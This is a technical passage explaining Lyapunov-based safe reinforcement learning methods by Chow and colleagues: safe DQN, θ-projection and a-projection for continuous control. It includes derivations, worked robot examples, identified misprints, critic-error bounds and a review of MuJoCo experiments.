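where $\pi_k$ is the current baseline. The algorithms differ in how they train $Q_c$. Safe DPI evaluates the current policy, as SPI does. Safe DQN assumes that the robot will follow the improved action probabilities from $x'$ onwards, as in SVI.

Both algorithms use the constant auxiliary cost. A constant $\varepsilon$ per step adds $\varepsilon$ times the remaining number of steps to the total, so the state-action Lyapunov function is

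$$Q_L(x,a)=Q_D(x,a)+\varepsilon\,Q_T(x,a),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{d_0-\sum_a\pi_k(a|x_0)\,Q_D(x_0,a)}{\sum_a\pi_k(a|x_0)\,Q_T(x_0,a)}.$$

If the critics predict two obstacle touches over a 60-step trip, a budget of 5 gives $\varepsilon=0.05$. Because $\varepsilon$ only multiplies $Q_T$, the algorithm can change it without training a new critic. But if $Q_D$ underestimates the safety cost at the start state, $\varepsilon$ will be too large and the policy may exceed the budget.

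With these critics, the algorithm can solve SPI's small linear program at any sampled state without a model of the dynamics. The exact definition of $Q_L$ contains the transition probabilities, but a learned critic takes the action as an input and estimates $Q_L(x,a)$ directly. One NeurIPS reviewer incorrectly concluded from Chow and colleagues' pseudocode that this step requires a model.

The same reviewer asked how long the learned versions take. Chow and colleagues do not report this, but their other figures allow an estimate. They trained on ten batches of 128 samples per episode, and safe DQN solves a linear program for every sample to get the improved action probabilities. At 7 milliseconds per program, this comes to about 9 seconds per episode, or roughly 50 hours for 20,000 episodes.

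### Replacing the linear program with one multiplier

A cheaper alternative, also from Chow and colleagues, adds a small entropy term to the linear program. At each state the algorithm then solves

$$\min_{\pi(\cdot|x)}\sum_a\pi(a|x)\big[Q_c(x,a)+\tau\log\pi(a|x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\pi(a|x)\,Q_L(x,a)\le b(x),$$

where $b(x)=\sum_a\pi_k(a|x)Q_L(x,a)+\varepsilon$ and $\tau>0$ is the weight of the entropy term. The constraint is the usual Lyapunov inequality with the baseline's term moved to the right. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the solution approaches that of the original program.

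To solve it, we attach a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ to the constraint. For a fixed $\lambda$, the best action probabilities have a closed form,

$$\pi_\lambda(a|x)=\frac{\exp\big(-[Q_c(x,a)+\lambda Q_L(x,a)]/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(-[Q_c(x,a')+\lambda Q_L(x,a')]/\tau\big)}.$$

Substituting them back leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone, which we have to maximise:

$$G(\lambda)=-\tau\log\sum_a\exp\big(-[Q_c(x,a)+\lambda Q_L(x,a)]/\tau\big)-\lambda\,b(x).$$

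Its derivative is $\sum_a\pi_\lambda(a|x)Q_L(x,a)-b(x)$. If this is zero or negative at $\lambda=0$, the constraint already holds and no multiplier is necessary. Otherwise, the right multiplier satisfies

$$\sum_a\pi_\lambda(a|x)\,Q_L(x,a)=b(x),$$

so the new policy uses exactly the allowance it has.

The appendix of the 2018 paper has a plus sign where this condition needs a minus, so it sets the sum of the two sides to zero instead of their difference. In general that equation has no solution, because non-negative terms sum to zero only if they are all zero. The polynomial form of the condition, which the appendix gives for computing $\lambda$, has the same error. The error is probably a misprint, since the function that Chow and colleagues differentiate has the correct sign.

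With the correct sign, the derivative of $\sum_a\pi_\lambda(a|x)Q_L(x,a)$ with respect to $\lambda$ is minus the variance of $Q_L$ under $\pi_\lambda$, divided by $\tau$. This average therefore never rises with $\lambda$, so the algorithm can find the multiplier by bisection.

We can check this on the robot that drives round a track. $Q_L$ was 5.8 for driving fast and 4.8 for driving slowly, and the baseline drove fast with probability 0.2, so its average was 5. Adding $\varepsilon=0.3$ gives $b=5.3$. The new average equals 5.3 when the robot drives fast half the time, as before. If a slow lap has a task cost 1 higher than a fast one, the odds of driving fast are $\exp((1-\lambda)/\tau)$ to one, so even odds require $\lambda=1$. At this value, a unit of safety cost counts as much as a unit of task cost, so the extra safety cost of driving fast cancels the task cost it saves.

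The Lagrangian method uses one multiplier for the whole problem, but here each state has its own.

### From action probabilities to a policy network

Solving this problem gives action probabilities only at the sampled states, but the agent needs a policy for every state. Chow and colleagues therefore use policy distillation, training a neural network to reproduce the computed probabilities. Training minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two probability distributions differ, based on comparing each with their average.

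The network also keeps the computation manageable. Each set of action probabilities depends on the baseline, which depends on the baseline before it. Without the network to store the current policy, the agent would have to keep all the old critics and work through this chain every time it chose an action. But the network only approximates the computed probabilities, so its policy may violate the Lyapunov condition slightly even at the sampled states. At other states, the agent relies on the network to generalise.

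To make learning more stable, Chow and colleagues suggest replacing the old policy $\pi_k$ with the mixture $(1-\alpha)\pi_k+\alpha\pi'$, where $\pi'$ is the improved policy. The mixture is safe if $\pi_k$ is feasible, because the left side of the linear constraint is then $\alpha$ times its value for $\pi'$, so it is at most $\alpha\varepsilon$, which is below $\varepsilon$.

### Starting from a random policy

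The safety theorem requires a feasible baseline, but Chow and colleagues started the learned versions from a random policy to make the task harder. Training episodes had 100 steps, half the limit they give for the task. A robot moving at random on a grid with 30 per cent obstacles spends about 30 of those steps on obstacles, six times the budget of 5, so the theorem does not cover the start of training.

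The formula for $\varepsilon$ still gives a value, but it is negative, here about −0.25 per step. Suppose the baseline on the track drives fast with probability 0.8, so its total safety cost is 8 and exceeds the budget of 5. The auxiliary cost is then $0.1\times(5-8)=-0.3$, and the constraint limits the new policy to driving fast with probability 0.5. That policy's safety cost is exactly 5, so a single update has made the policy feasible.

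This works whenever trips have a maximum length and the new policy meets the condition at every state. $L(x_0)$ equals the budget by construction, and the proof of feasibility doesn't use the baseline. But in the grid, many states have no action that lowers the allowance by 0.25 in one step, so the linear program has no solution there. In the entropy version, the multiplier then grows without limit, and the policy approaches always choosing the action with the lowest $Q_L$. This action often leads to a safer future, but a negative $\varepsilon$ also lowers $Q_L$ for actions that just make the trip longer. Chow and colleagues don't discuss this case, so the evidence that the method can recover from a random start comes from their training runs.

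### Results with learned critics

Chow and colleagues ran the learned versions with budgets of 1 and 5 and with two kinds of observation. The one-hot observation is a list of 625 numbers, all zero except for a 1 at the robot's position. The image observation shows the whole map and is processed by a convolutional network. They compared safe DQN and safe DPI with unconstrained DQN and DPI and with Lagrangian versions of both, whose fixed multipliers they chose by an extensive search.

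In all four settings, the safe algorithms learned to reach the goal with good returns, in some cases similar to those of the unconstrained algorithms. The Lagrangian versions often had lower returns, violated the budget more often during training and were very sensitive to their starting conditions. With one-hot observations and a budget of 5, they did not stay safe throughout training. When Chow and colleagues adjusted the multiplier during training, the Lagrangian versions behaved similarly or worse.

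The paper reports that once safe DQN or safe DPI had found a safe policy, all later policies remained safe. This matches the theorem that one feasible policy leads to another if the critics are accurate. But the claim does not cover the period before the first safe policy, when a real robot would also be hitting obstacles. The published curves are also averages over trials, so a violation in one run might not be visible.

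The length of the unsafe period matters in practice. *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) tested safe DQN on a similar grid, also with 30 per cent obstacles and 100-step episodes, and found that it reached a safe policy only at the end of training. The paper's own method satisfied the constraint from the first episodes. Its authors had an interest in showing a weakness of safe DQN, and Chow and colleagues in showing its strengths, but the two results are compatible because a policy can take a long time to become safe and then stay safe.

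The safety curves also need to be read together with the returns, because a robot that stays in an obstacle-free area near its start until time runs out is almost perfectly safe but never reaches its goal. The safe algorithms' good returns show that they did not learn this behavior.

### How far the grid results carry

On a small grid, the exact linear program can compute the best feasible policy, so we can measure how much worse SPI performs. This is hard to do in a larger problem.

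However, results on the grid may overstate how well SPI works. SPI does badly when touching an obstacle saves much more time in one state than in another, as in the fork example. The savings differ much less on an open grid, because going around a single obstacle takes at most two extra moves unless other obstacles or the edge of the grid are in the way. They differ more where obstacles form walls. Randomly placed obstacles on a large grid almost always block every free route across it once they cover more than about 41 per cent of the cells, so only the highest densities tested force the robot to decide which walls to cross. A building with a few long walls could be harder for SPI.

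The one-hot experiments are an easy test of learning. A table of 2,500 numbers, one for each cell and move, could store the critic, and 20,000 episodes of 100 steps provide about 800 samples per entry. The observation does not show where the obstacles are, so the robot can learn to avoid them only if they stay in the same places throughout training. The image version is harder because the network has to extract the robot's position from a picture. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the known-model results came from unseen grids. That question matters more for the image-based agents than for planning, where the algorithm knows each grid in advance. Chow and colleagues report no separate test of those agents on new layouts.

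Another reviewer noted that the paper lacked a comparison with methods that guarantee each policy is at least as good as the last. If we add the safety cost to the task cost as a penalty, such a method never increases the combined cost. It can still exceed the safety budget, because a large enough saving in time can outweigh an extra obstacle touch. The reviewer accepted this difference after reading Chow and colleagues' response.

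A third reviewer called the experiments very small and asked whether the method would work on standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The appendix already contained a version for continuous actions, which approximates $Q_c$ and $Q_L$ by quadratic functions of the action and therefore gives a Gaussian policy. Chow and colleagues did not test this version in 2018. They left policy-gradient algorithms, a comparison with CPO on continuous problems and real-world trials for future work.

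## Extension to deep policy-gradient methods

SPI and safe DQN assign a probability to every action, which is easy for a grid robot with four moves. But most physical robots choose from a continuous range of actions. The simulated four-legged robot in Achiam and colleagues' experiments takes eight continuous inputs at each step, and dividing each into ten levels would give 100 million actions.

With continuous actions, the Lyapunov condition becomes

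$$\int\big(\pi(a|x)-\pi_B(a|x)\big)\,Q_L(x,a)\,da\;\le\;\varepsilon(x)\quad\text{for every state }x.$$

With continuous actions, the linear program at each state has infinitely many unknowns, and its constraint contains an integral that usually has no closed form when a neural network supplies $Q_L$. If the states are also continuous, there are infinitely many constraints as well. The 2018 agent solved the program at sampled states and trained a network to reproduce the solutions, but here even the program at a single state is too hard to solve.

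Chow and colleagues proposed two ways around this problem in 2019. The first, θ-projection, limits how an update may change the policy network's parameters. The second, a-projection, corrects each action the network outputs. Both use the constant auxiliary cost $\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)(d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0))$. Chow, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the paper, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, in 2021.

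### PPO and DDPG

Both projections build on policy-gradient algorithms, which estimate how the expected task cost depends on the network's parameters $\theta$ and then move $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers it. For a policy that draws its actions at random, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta C_{\pi_\theta}(x_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|x)\,Q_c(x,a)\big],$$

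where the average runs over the states and actions that the policy itself produces, with later steps discounted. Following this gradient downhill makes actions with a low $Q_c$ more likely.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an on-policy algorithm, meaning that it learns only from the current policy's data, so it collects new trajectories before each update. The variant that Chow and colleagues use minimises the estimated task cost plus a penalty of $\beta$ times the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old policy and the new one, and adjusts $\beta$ during training to keep the steps moderate.

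Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a network that outputs a single action $\pi_\theta(x)$, together with a critic $Q_c(x,a)$. The critic's gradient with respect to the action gives the direction in which to move the action, and the chain rule converts this into an update to $\theta$. DDPG is off-policy, so its critic can also learn from earlier policies' transitions in a replay buffer, which can greatly reduce the data needed. Chow and colleagues count this as an advantage over CPO, which they say combines easily only with on-policy algorithms.

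With θ-projection, the safe versions are called SPPO and SDDPG. With a-projection, they are SPPO-a and SDDPG-a.

### Projecting the parameters

The θ-projection starts from an estimate of the new policy's task cost. The exact change in task cost depends on the states the new policy will visit, but the agent only has data on the states the baseline visits. Chow and colleagues bound the resulting error by $\beta$ times the average KL divergence. Adding this bound to the estimate gives an upper limit on the new task cost, so an update that lowers the limit below the old cost must improve the policy.

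Trust-region theory gives a value of $\beta$ for which this works. In practice, Chow and colleagues tune $\beta$ instead, so SPI's proof that no update raises the task cost does not apply.

The upper limit is still a complicated function of $\theta$, so they approximate it near the baseline's parameters $\theta_B$. Let $\Delta=\theta-\theta_B$ be the change in the parameters and $g$ the gradient of the estimated task cost at $\theta_B$. The KL divergence is zero at $\Delta=0$ and cannot be negative, so it has no linear term there. Its leading term is $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The Lyapunov constraint at each state becomes linear in $\Delta$ in the same way, which gives

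$$\min_\Delta\; g^\top\Delta+\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad b(x)^\top\Delta\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every }x,$$

with $b(x)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[Q_L(x,a)]$ at $\theta_B$.

There is still one constraint per state. Requiring all of them to hold is the same as requiring the worst one to hold, but the maximum over states is not differentiable, which can make training unstable. Chow and colleagues therefore replace "every state" with an average over sampled states:

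$$\bar b^\top\Delta\le\varepsilon,\qquad \bar b=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M b(x_i).$$

They cite trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), which CPO extends, as a precedent. TRPO replaces a limit on the largest KL divergence with a limit on the average one.

With a single linear constraint, the problem has a closed-form solution:

$$\Delta=-\frac1\beta H^{-1}(g+\lambda\bar b),\qquad \lambda=\left[\frac{-\beta\varepsilon-g^\top H^{-1}\bar b}{\bar b^\top H^{-1}\bar b}\right]_+,$$

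where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. If the ordinary policy-gradient step $-H^{-1}g/\beta$ meets the constraint, $\lambda$ is zero and the step stays as it is. Otherwise the solution is the nearest step that meets the constraint, with $H$ defining the distance, which is why the method is a projection. The multiplier resembles the one in the Lagrangian method, but the algorithm computes it afresh at every update and does not have to wait for it to catch up with the policy.

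The pseudocode in both versions of the paper differs from this derivation. It computes both gradients with the task critic, which is presumably a misprint, since the safety cost would then not affect the constraint gradient. It also compares a gradient summed over a whole trajectory with the allowance for a single step. If followed literally, this comparison would let an update at $\gamma=0.99$ use only about one per cent of the unused budget, to first order.

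### The same constraint as CPO

With a constant auxiliary cost, the Lyapunov function is the baseline's safety value function plus the same amount at every state, $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The state-action version is therefore

$$Q_L(x,a)=Q_D(x,a)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $Q_D$ is the baseline's expected safety cost after taking action $a$ in state $x$. The extra term is the same for every action, so it drops out of the gradient. We can compute $\bar b$ from $Q_D$ alone. Substituting the formula for $\varepsilon$ into $\bar b^\top\Delta\le\varepsilon$ and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives

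$$D_{\pi_B}(x_0)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\bar b^\top\Delta\;\le\;d_0.$$

If the sampled states are drawn from the baseline policy's discounted state distribution, $\bar b/(1-\gamma)$ is the gradient of the total safety cost. The left side of the constraint is then a first-order prediction of the new policy's safety cost, and the constraint keeps this prediction within budget. This is the same linearised constraint that CPO uses. Chow and colleagues conclude that CPO without its line search is a special case of θ-projection.

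The equivalence also means that the Lyapunov function $L$ has no effect on this update. The per-state condition protected the exact method when a new policy visited different states, and averaging it removes that protection.

In the earlier example with two forks, a policy met the same averaged constraint even though its safety cost was twice the budget. The constraints at the individual forks are already linear in the turning probabilities, so a better linear approximation would not have helped. In SPPO, only the KL penalty discourages such a large step.

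CPO has more safeguards against unsafe updates than SPPO. It sets a hard limit on the average KL divergence, whereas PPO only penalizes it. CPO also runs a backtracking line search, which SPPO lacks, to shorten each step until the sampled estimates of the constraints are acceptable. This catches steps that satisfy the constraints only under the linear approximation, although the estimates still rely on states sampled from the old policy.

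Chow and colleagues omit the line search partly because it prevents end-to-end training, in which gradients flow through every part of the algorithm. In 2019 they claimed end-to-end training as an advantage of both projections over CPO, but in the 2021 version they claimed it only for a-projection.

### Projecting the action

An agent has to satisfy the Lyapunov condition at infinitely many states, but it occupies only one at a time, so the a-projection checks the condition at the current state when the agent chooses an action. Chow and colleagues do this by adapting the safety layer, a final layer of the policy network that replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. Dalal and colleagues introduced the layer in 2018 for constraints on a single step. It can also be used in a CMDP because a Lyapunov function turns a budget for the whole trajectory into one constraint per state.

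Let $\hat a$ be the action that the network proposes and $a_B=\pi_B(x)$ the baseline's action. For deterministic policies, the Lyapunov condition at $x$ is $Q_L(x,a)-Q_L(x,a_B)\le\varepsilon$. The layer replaces the left side with a linear approximation, using the gradient $g_L=\nabla_aQ_L(x,a)$ at $a_B$, and solves

$$\min_a\;\tfrac12\|a-\hat a\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_L^\top(a-a_B)\le\varepsilon.$$

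If $\hat a$ meets the constraint, it is the solution. Otherwise, the nearest allowed action lies on the boundary. To find it, we add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ and set the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero:

$$a-\hat a+\lambda g_L=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\hat a-\lambda g_L.$$

The correction points against the gradient, the direction in which the predicted safety cost falls fastest. Requiring $g_L^\top(a-a_B)=\varepsilon$ then fixes its size, and both cases together give

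$$\lambda=\left[\frac{g_L^\top(\hat a-a_B)-\varepsilon}{g_L^\top g_L}\right]_+.$$

Consider a robot whose action consists of a speed and a turning rate. The discount factor is 0.99, the budget is 25 and the baseline's safety cost is 15, so $\varepsilon=0.01\times10=0.1$. In the current state the baseline stands still, $a_B=(0,0)$, and the gradient is $(2,0)$, so only the speed affects the predicted safety cost. The network proposes $(0.5,0.3)$, which would raise the predicted cost by 1. This exceeds the allowance by 0.9, so

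$$\lambda=\frac{0.9}{4}=0.225,\qquad a=(0.5,0.3)-0.225\,(2,0)=(0.05,0.3).$$

The robot turns as proposed but slows to a crawl, because 0.05 is the highest speed that the constraint permits.

The 2019 paper prints a plus sign before the correction, which contradicts the optimality condition. With the plus sign, the layer would return $(0.95,0.3)$, raising the predicted cost by 1.9 and exceeding the allowance by twice as much as the original proposal does. The 2021 version has the correct minus sign. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the 2019 text describes the correction as a projection onto the safe region. Even so, a program that used the printed formula would make unsafe actions worse.

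The 2021 version also minimises a different distance,

$$\frac{1-\eta}{2}\|a-\hat a\|^2+\frac{\eta}{2}\|a-a_B\|^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The layer first mixes the proposal and the baseline action in proportions $1-\eta$ and $\eta$, then corrects the mixture as before. With $\eta=0.5$, the mixture in the example is $(0.25,0.15)$ and the result is $(0.05,0.15)$. The robot now turns half as fast, although turning has no effect on the predicted safety cost. In return it stays closer to the baseline action, where the linear approximation is more accurate.

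The layer needs only a little arithmetic for a single safety constraint. The same formula works for several constraints if at most one requires a correction at a time. Otherwise, the network can include a numerical solver for the quadratic problem.

Training can also backpropagate through the layer. In the example, the final speed is 0.05 whether the network proposes 0.5 or 0.6, so the derivative of the final speed with respect to the proposed speed is zero, and the gradient changes only the turning rate at this state. More generally, an active constraint removes the component of the update along $g_L$.

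Chow and colleagues' derivation is for deterministic policies, but the 2021 experiments use Gaussian policies with a learned mean and a fixed variance. Correcting the mean is enough to first order, because the Lyapunov condition applies to the average over actions, and the average of a linear function depends only on the mean. Chow and colleagues leave policies with a learned variance to future work.

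Chow and colleagues also describe a-projection as often less conservative than θ-projection, and the 2021 abstract adds "in practice" to the claim. However, if the Lyapunov condition holds at every state, it also holds on average, so apart from differences in linearisation, a-projection allows fewer policies. Any advantage must come from something else, such as smoother gradients during training, which is one of the explanations they suggest.

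The comparison does not clearly separate θ-projection from the safety layer, because the pseudocode for θ-projection also ends with that layer, a step the text does not mention. If the experiments included it, SPPO and SDDPG corrected their actions as well as their parameters.

### Where the proof stops applying

Chow and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their algorithms guarantee "near-constraint satisfaction" at every update. In the 2021 version, they replaced "guaranteeing" with "enforcing" and acknowledged "no provable safety guarantee", because the algorithms do not account for errors in the learned functions. They do not say in either version how close the safety cost stays to the budget.

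The exact proof needs several conditions that the deep-learning versions meet only in part.

| Condition in the proof | θ-projection | a-projection |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint holds at every state | Only on average over sampled states | At every state where the agent acts |
| The constraint uses the exact change in $Q_L$ | Linear in the parameters | Linear in the action |
| $Q_L$ and the start-state safety cost are exact | Learned estimates | Learned estimates |
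| The baseline is the policy that the critics evaluate | Yes, with accurate critics | Only if the baseline includes the safety layer |

Averaging lets some states exceed their allowance, which makes their gaps in the gap identity negative. The weight of each negative gap depends on how often the new policy visits that state. The a-projection avoids this problem if its linear approximation is accurate.

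That approximation can fail badly even with a perfect critic. Suppose turning sharply is dangerous in either direction, so the safety cost of an action with speed $v$ and turning rate $w$ exceeds the baseline's by $2v+5w^2$. At the baseline action, where $v=w=0$, the gradient is still $(2,0)$. The layer returns $(0.05,0.3)$ as before, but the true increase is $0.1+0.45=0.55$ instead of the allowed 0.1. If the same excess of 0.45 occurred at every state, the discounted total would exceed the budget by 45. With $\eta=0.5$, the turning rate halves and the excess at each state falls to a quarter, about 0.11.

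In θ-projection, the KL penalty serves the same purpose by keeping the new parameters close to the old ones. According to the appendix of the 2021 version, the higher-order terms are then much smaller than the linear one "for most practical purposes". This argument makes the approximation plausible for small steps but doesn't bound the error.

With off-policy data, the replay buffer contains transitions from many earlier policies, so the safety critic may be most accurate in the states those policies visited and less accurate in the states the current policy visits. Chow and colleagues note that this mismatch, known as covariate shift, makes it harder for the DDPG versions to satisfy the constraint. PPO trains on the current policy's trajectories, but even these contain little information about states that only the new policy will reach.

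While the network trains in a-projection, the safety layer measures each change from a fixed baseline policy $\pi_B$. The theorem allows any number of training steps against one baseline. Updating the baseline is difficult because the agent runs the corrected policy, so the next baseline must be that policy, including its safety layer. That layer depends on the previous baseline, whose own layer depends on the one before it. The 2018 algorithm avoided a similar chain by training a new network to reproduce each improved policy.

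The pseudocode for a-projection sets the baseline to $\pi_{\theta_k}$ without specifying whether this includes the layer. If it means the network alone, the layer can later accept a proposal it had previously corrected. In the example, the uncorrected proposal $(0.5,0.3)$ would become the next baseline action. If the network proposed it again, the change from the baseline would be zero, so the layer would leave it uncorrected unless $\varepsilon$ had become negative.

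### How critic errors add up

Chow and colleagues give no bound on the effect of an inaccurate critic, but we can derive one from the gap identity. Suppose the algorithm enforces the Lyapunov condition at every state, without a linear approximation, using an estimate $\hat Q_L$ that is never wrong by more than $\delta$. The true left side of the condition can then exceed $\varepsilon$ only by as much as the error affects the difference between the two policies:

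$$\begin{aligned}
\int(\pi-\pi_B)\,Q_L\,da
&=\int(\pi-\pi_B)\,\hat Q_L\,da+\int(\pi-\pi_B)(Q_L-\hat Q_L)\,da\\
&\le\varepsilon+\delta\int|\pi-\pi_B|\,da\\
&=\varepsilon+2\delta\,\mathrm{TV}(x).
\end{aligned}$$

The last line uses the definition of total variation distance. The gap at each state is therefore at least $-2\delta\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$. The discount weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the new policy's safety cost is at most

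$$L(x_0)+\frac{2\delta\max_x\mathrm{TV}(x)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The allowance at the start state may also be wrong. The algorithm computes $\varepsilon$ from an estimate $\hat D$ of the baseline's safety cost, which gives $L(x_0)=D_{\pi_B}(x_0)+(d_0-\hat D)$. If $\hat D$ is too low by at most $\delta'$, this is at most $d_0+\delta'$. Altogether,

$$D_\pi(x_0)\;\le\;d_0+\frac{2\delta\max_x\mathrm{TV}(x)}{1-\gamma}+\delta'.$$

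With $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the middle term is 20 if the new policy differs completely from the baseline at some state, a total variation distance of 1. On a budget of 25, the safety cost could then reach 45 even with a perfect estimate at the start state. If the distance is at most 0.1 everywhere, the middle term falls to 2. For a Gaussian policy with fixed variance, a distance of 0.1 means moving the mean by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

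A critic error of 0.1 is less than one per cent of a safety value of 15, but it equals the allowance $\varepsilon$ in the example with the speed and turning rate. The critic's error can therefore be as large as the quantity that the constraint controls. As the policy approaches the budget, $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, but the error does not necessarily shrink with it.

The constraint at a state depends only on differences in $\hat Q_L$ between actions, so an error common to all actions, such as an overestimate of 3, cancels there. At the start state, such an error still affects $\hat D$.

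The bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas CPO's worst-case violation grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The two bounds cover different errors. CPO's bound assumes exact values and covers the error from the shift in visited states, which does not arise when a condition is enforced at every state. SPPO uses the averaged constraint, so it can have both kinds of error.

For deterministic policies the bound is much less useful, because two policies that choose different actions have a total variation distance of 1 even if the actions are almost identical. A more useful bound holds if the critic's error changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance between actions. The error then contributes at most $\kappa\|\pi(x)-\pi_B(x)\|$ at a state. With $\kappa=0.5$ and actions at most 0.1 apart, the total contribution at $\gamma=0.99$ is at most 5.

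Another reason the safety layer needs such a limit is that it uses only the critic's slope. Suppose the true $Q_L$ rises with speed $v$ at a rate of 2, and the critic's error is $-0.1\sin(20v)$. The error never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude, but at $v=0$ its slope is −2, which cancels the true slope completely. The layer would therefore predict no increase in $Q_L$ from driving faster and would pass on the proposed speed of 0.5, although the true increase is 1. Accurate predictions of the safety cost are thus not enough to establish that a critic's gradient is safe to use.

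### When the policy is already over budget

A bad update can leave the current policy infeasible, in which case $\varepsilon$ becomes negative. The formula for θ-projection still has a solution as long as $\bar b$ is not zero, but the step must bring the predicted safety cost back down to the budget, however large that step has to be. The linear approximation is least reliable for large steps.

The a-projection has more trouble because a small gradient can require a very large change in the action. If the baseline's safety cost is 35 and the budget is 25, then $\varepsilon=-0.1$ at $\gamma=0.99$, so every action must be safer than the baseline's. Moving the baseline action by 0.05 is enough if the gradient has length 2. But if the gradient has length 0.001, as it might in an empty corridor, the action has to move by 100, which is far beyond a motor's range.

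For such cases, Chow and colleagues add a safeguard update, which ignores the task and lowers only the safety cost:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha_{\text{sg}}\,\nabla_\theta D_{\pi_\theta}(x_0)\big|_{\theta=\theta_k}.$$

The safeguard is based on CPO's recovery step. In Achiam and colleagues' version, $H$ shapes the direction of the step, the trust region sets its length, and a line search follows. The safeguard instead uses the plain gradient and a learning rate $\alpha_{\text{sg}}$ chosen by the designer. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a high rate returns the policy to the budget quickly but may make it overly cautious. In their 2019 simulations, the settings they tuned separately for each algorithm included whether to use the safeguard.

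The safeguard only limits how long a violation lasts. The agent has to run the infeasible policy, or at least estimate its safety cost, before it can tell that a correction is necessary. If the budget is 25 and the critic estimates the safety cost at 24 when it is actually 28, the safeguard is not triggered.

Tightening the budget can prevent some violations. Chow and colleagues suggest enforcing a reduced limit, $d_0$ times a factor below 1. Enforcing 20 instead of 25 leaves a buffer of 5, which covers the middle term of 2 from the error bound and an error of up to 3 at the start state. Covering the middle term of 20 would require a limit of 5, so the agent would have to give up most of its budget in advance.

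Another option is cost shaping, which Achiam and colleagues used with CPO. They increased the safety cost by a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This raises the cost before the agent reaches danger and gives the critic a smoother function to learn. In their experiments, cost shaping almost completely compensated for CPO's approximation errors. Chow and colleagues considered the technique but objected that designing the extra cost requires knowledge of the environment.

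## Experiments in simulated control and on a robot

No proof covers the deep-learning versions, so we can learn only from experiments how well they keep to a budget. In 2019 Chow and colleagues tested them on four simulated control tasks, a simulated navigation problem and a wheeled service robot called Fetch.

### Four simulated tasks

The four control tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Chow and colleagues made the first by adding a speed limit to a standard running task and took the other three from Achiam and colleagues' work on CPO.

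| Task | Goal | Safety cost | Steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | A two-legged robot runs fast | 1 per step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | A point mass runs round a circle of radius 15 | 1 per step more than 2.5 left or right of the centre | 65 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | A point mass collects 2 apples | 1 for each of 8 bombs it hits | 15 | 4 (DDPG), 2 (PPO) |
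| Ant-Gather | A four-legged robot collects 8 apples | 1 for each of 8 bombs it hits | up to 500 | 10 (DDPG), 5 (PPO) |

In HalfCheetah-Safe, the constraint lets the robot break the speed limit on a quarter of its steps, and the safety cost ignores how far over the limit it goes. A policy could therefore satisfy the constraint by running very fast for 50 steps and moving slowly for the other 150. The trained agent apparently did not do this, since in the 2021 version Chow and colleagues describe its movement as slower but much smoother than that of the PPO and Lagrangian agents.

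In Point-Circle, the task conflicts directly with the constraint. Only about 11 per cent of the circle lies inside the safe strip, so an agent that runs all the way round spends most of its time outside it.

The conflict is much weaker in the two Gather tasks, because the task reward already penalises bombs and so gives even an agent with no safety constraint good reason to avoid them. An apple earns 10 points, and a bomb loses 10 in Point-Gather and 20 in Ant-Gather.

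The published numbers for these two tasks also seem inconsistent. With two apples to collect, a Point-Gather agent that hits more than two bombs on average must have a negative average return. But the axes of the return plots in the 2021 version run from 0 to 14. If the curves stay within those axes and include the bomb penalty, every agent met both budgets. Yet Chow and colleagues report that the unconstrained agents exceeded them. Perhaps the plotted returns leave out the penalty, or the experiments used a different reward. In Ant-Gather, the DDPG budget of 10 is larger than the number of bombs, so no agent could exceed it unless bombs reappear after a hit.

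### Seeds and tuning

For each task, Chow and colleagues plot one set of learning curves for DDPG and one for PPO. Each set includes the unconstrained algorithm and its Lagrangian, θ-projection and a-projection versions. Each curve is an average over ten random seeds, with a shaded band of one standard deviation.

They tuned each algorithm separately by grid search over the learning rates, the batch size, the weight of the KL penalty, a smoothing parameter for the critics' estimates, whether to use natural gradients and whether to use the safeguard update. They then chose the best setting by return "plus certain degree of constraint satisfaction", but did not say how they weighted the two. Giving more weight to return leads to riskier settings, so the curves depend partly on this weighting.

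The search also matters for the claim of safety during training, because the curves show only the winning settings. Two values for each of the six factors would already give 64 combinations. Failed runs do no harm in a simulator, but an engineer tuning the method on a real robot would have to run every combination, including those that exceed the budget.

### What the curves show

According to Chow and colleagues, both projections learned stably, quickly brought the safety cost below the budget and reached reasonable returns. The unconstrained agents exceeded the budget, and the Lagrangian agents' safety cost moved up and down around it. The appendix compares the Lagrangian method with the projections task by task:

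| Task | Lagrangian method with DDPG | Lagrangian method with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | Much lower return than one of the projections | Exceeds the budget in training; the projections do not |
| Point-Circle | Much higher return, but more violations | Similar return and safety |
| Point-Gather | Much lower return than one of the projections | Exceeds the budget in training; the projections do not |
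| Ant-Gather | Much lower return than one of the projections | Exceeds the budget in training; the projections do not |

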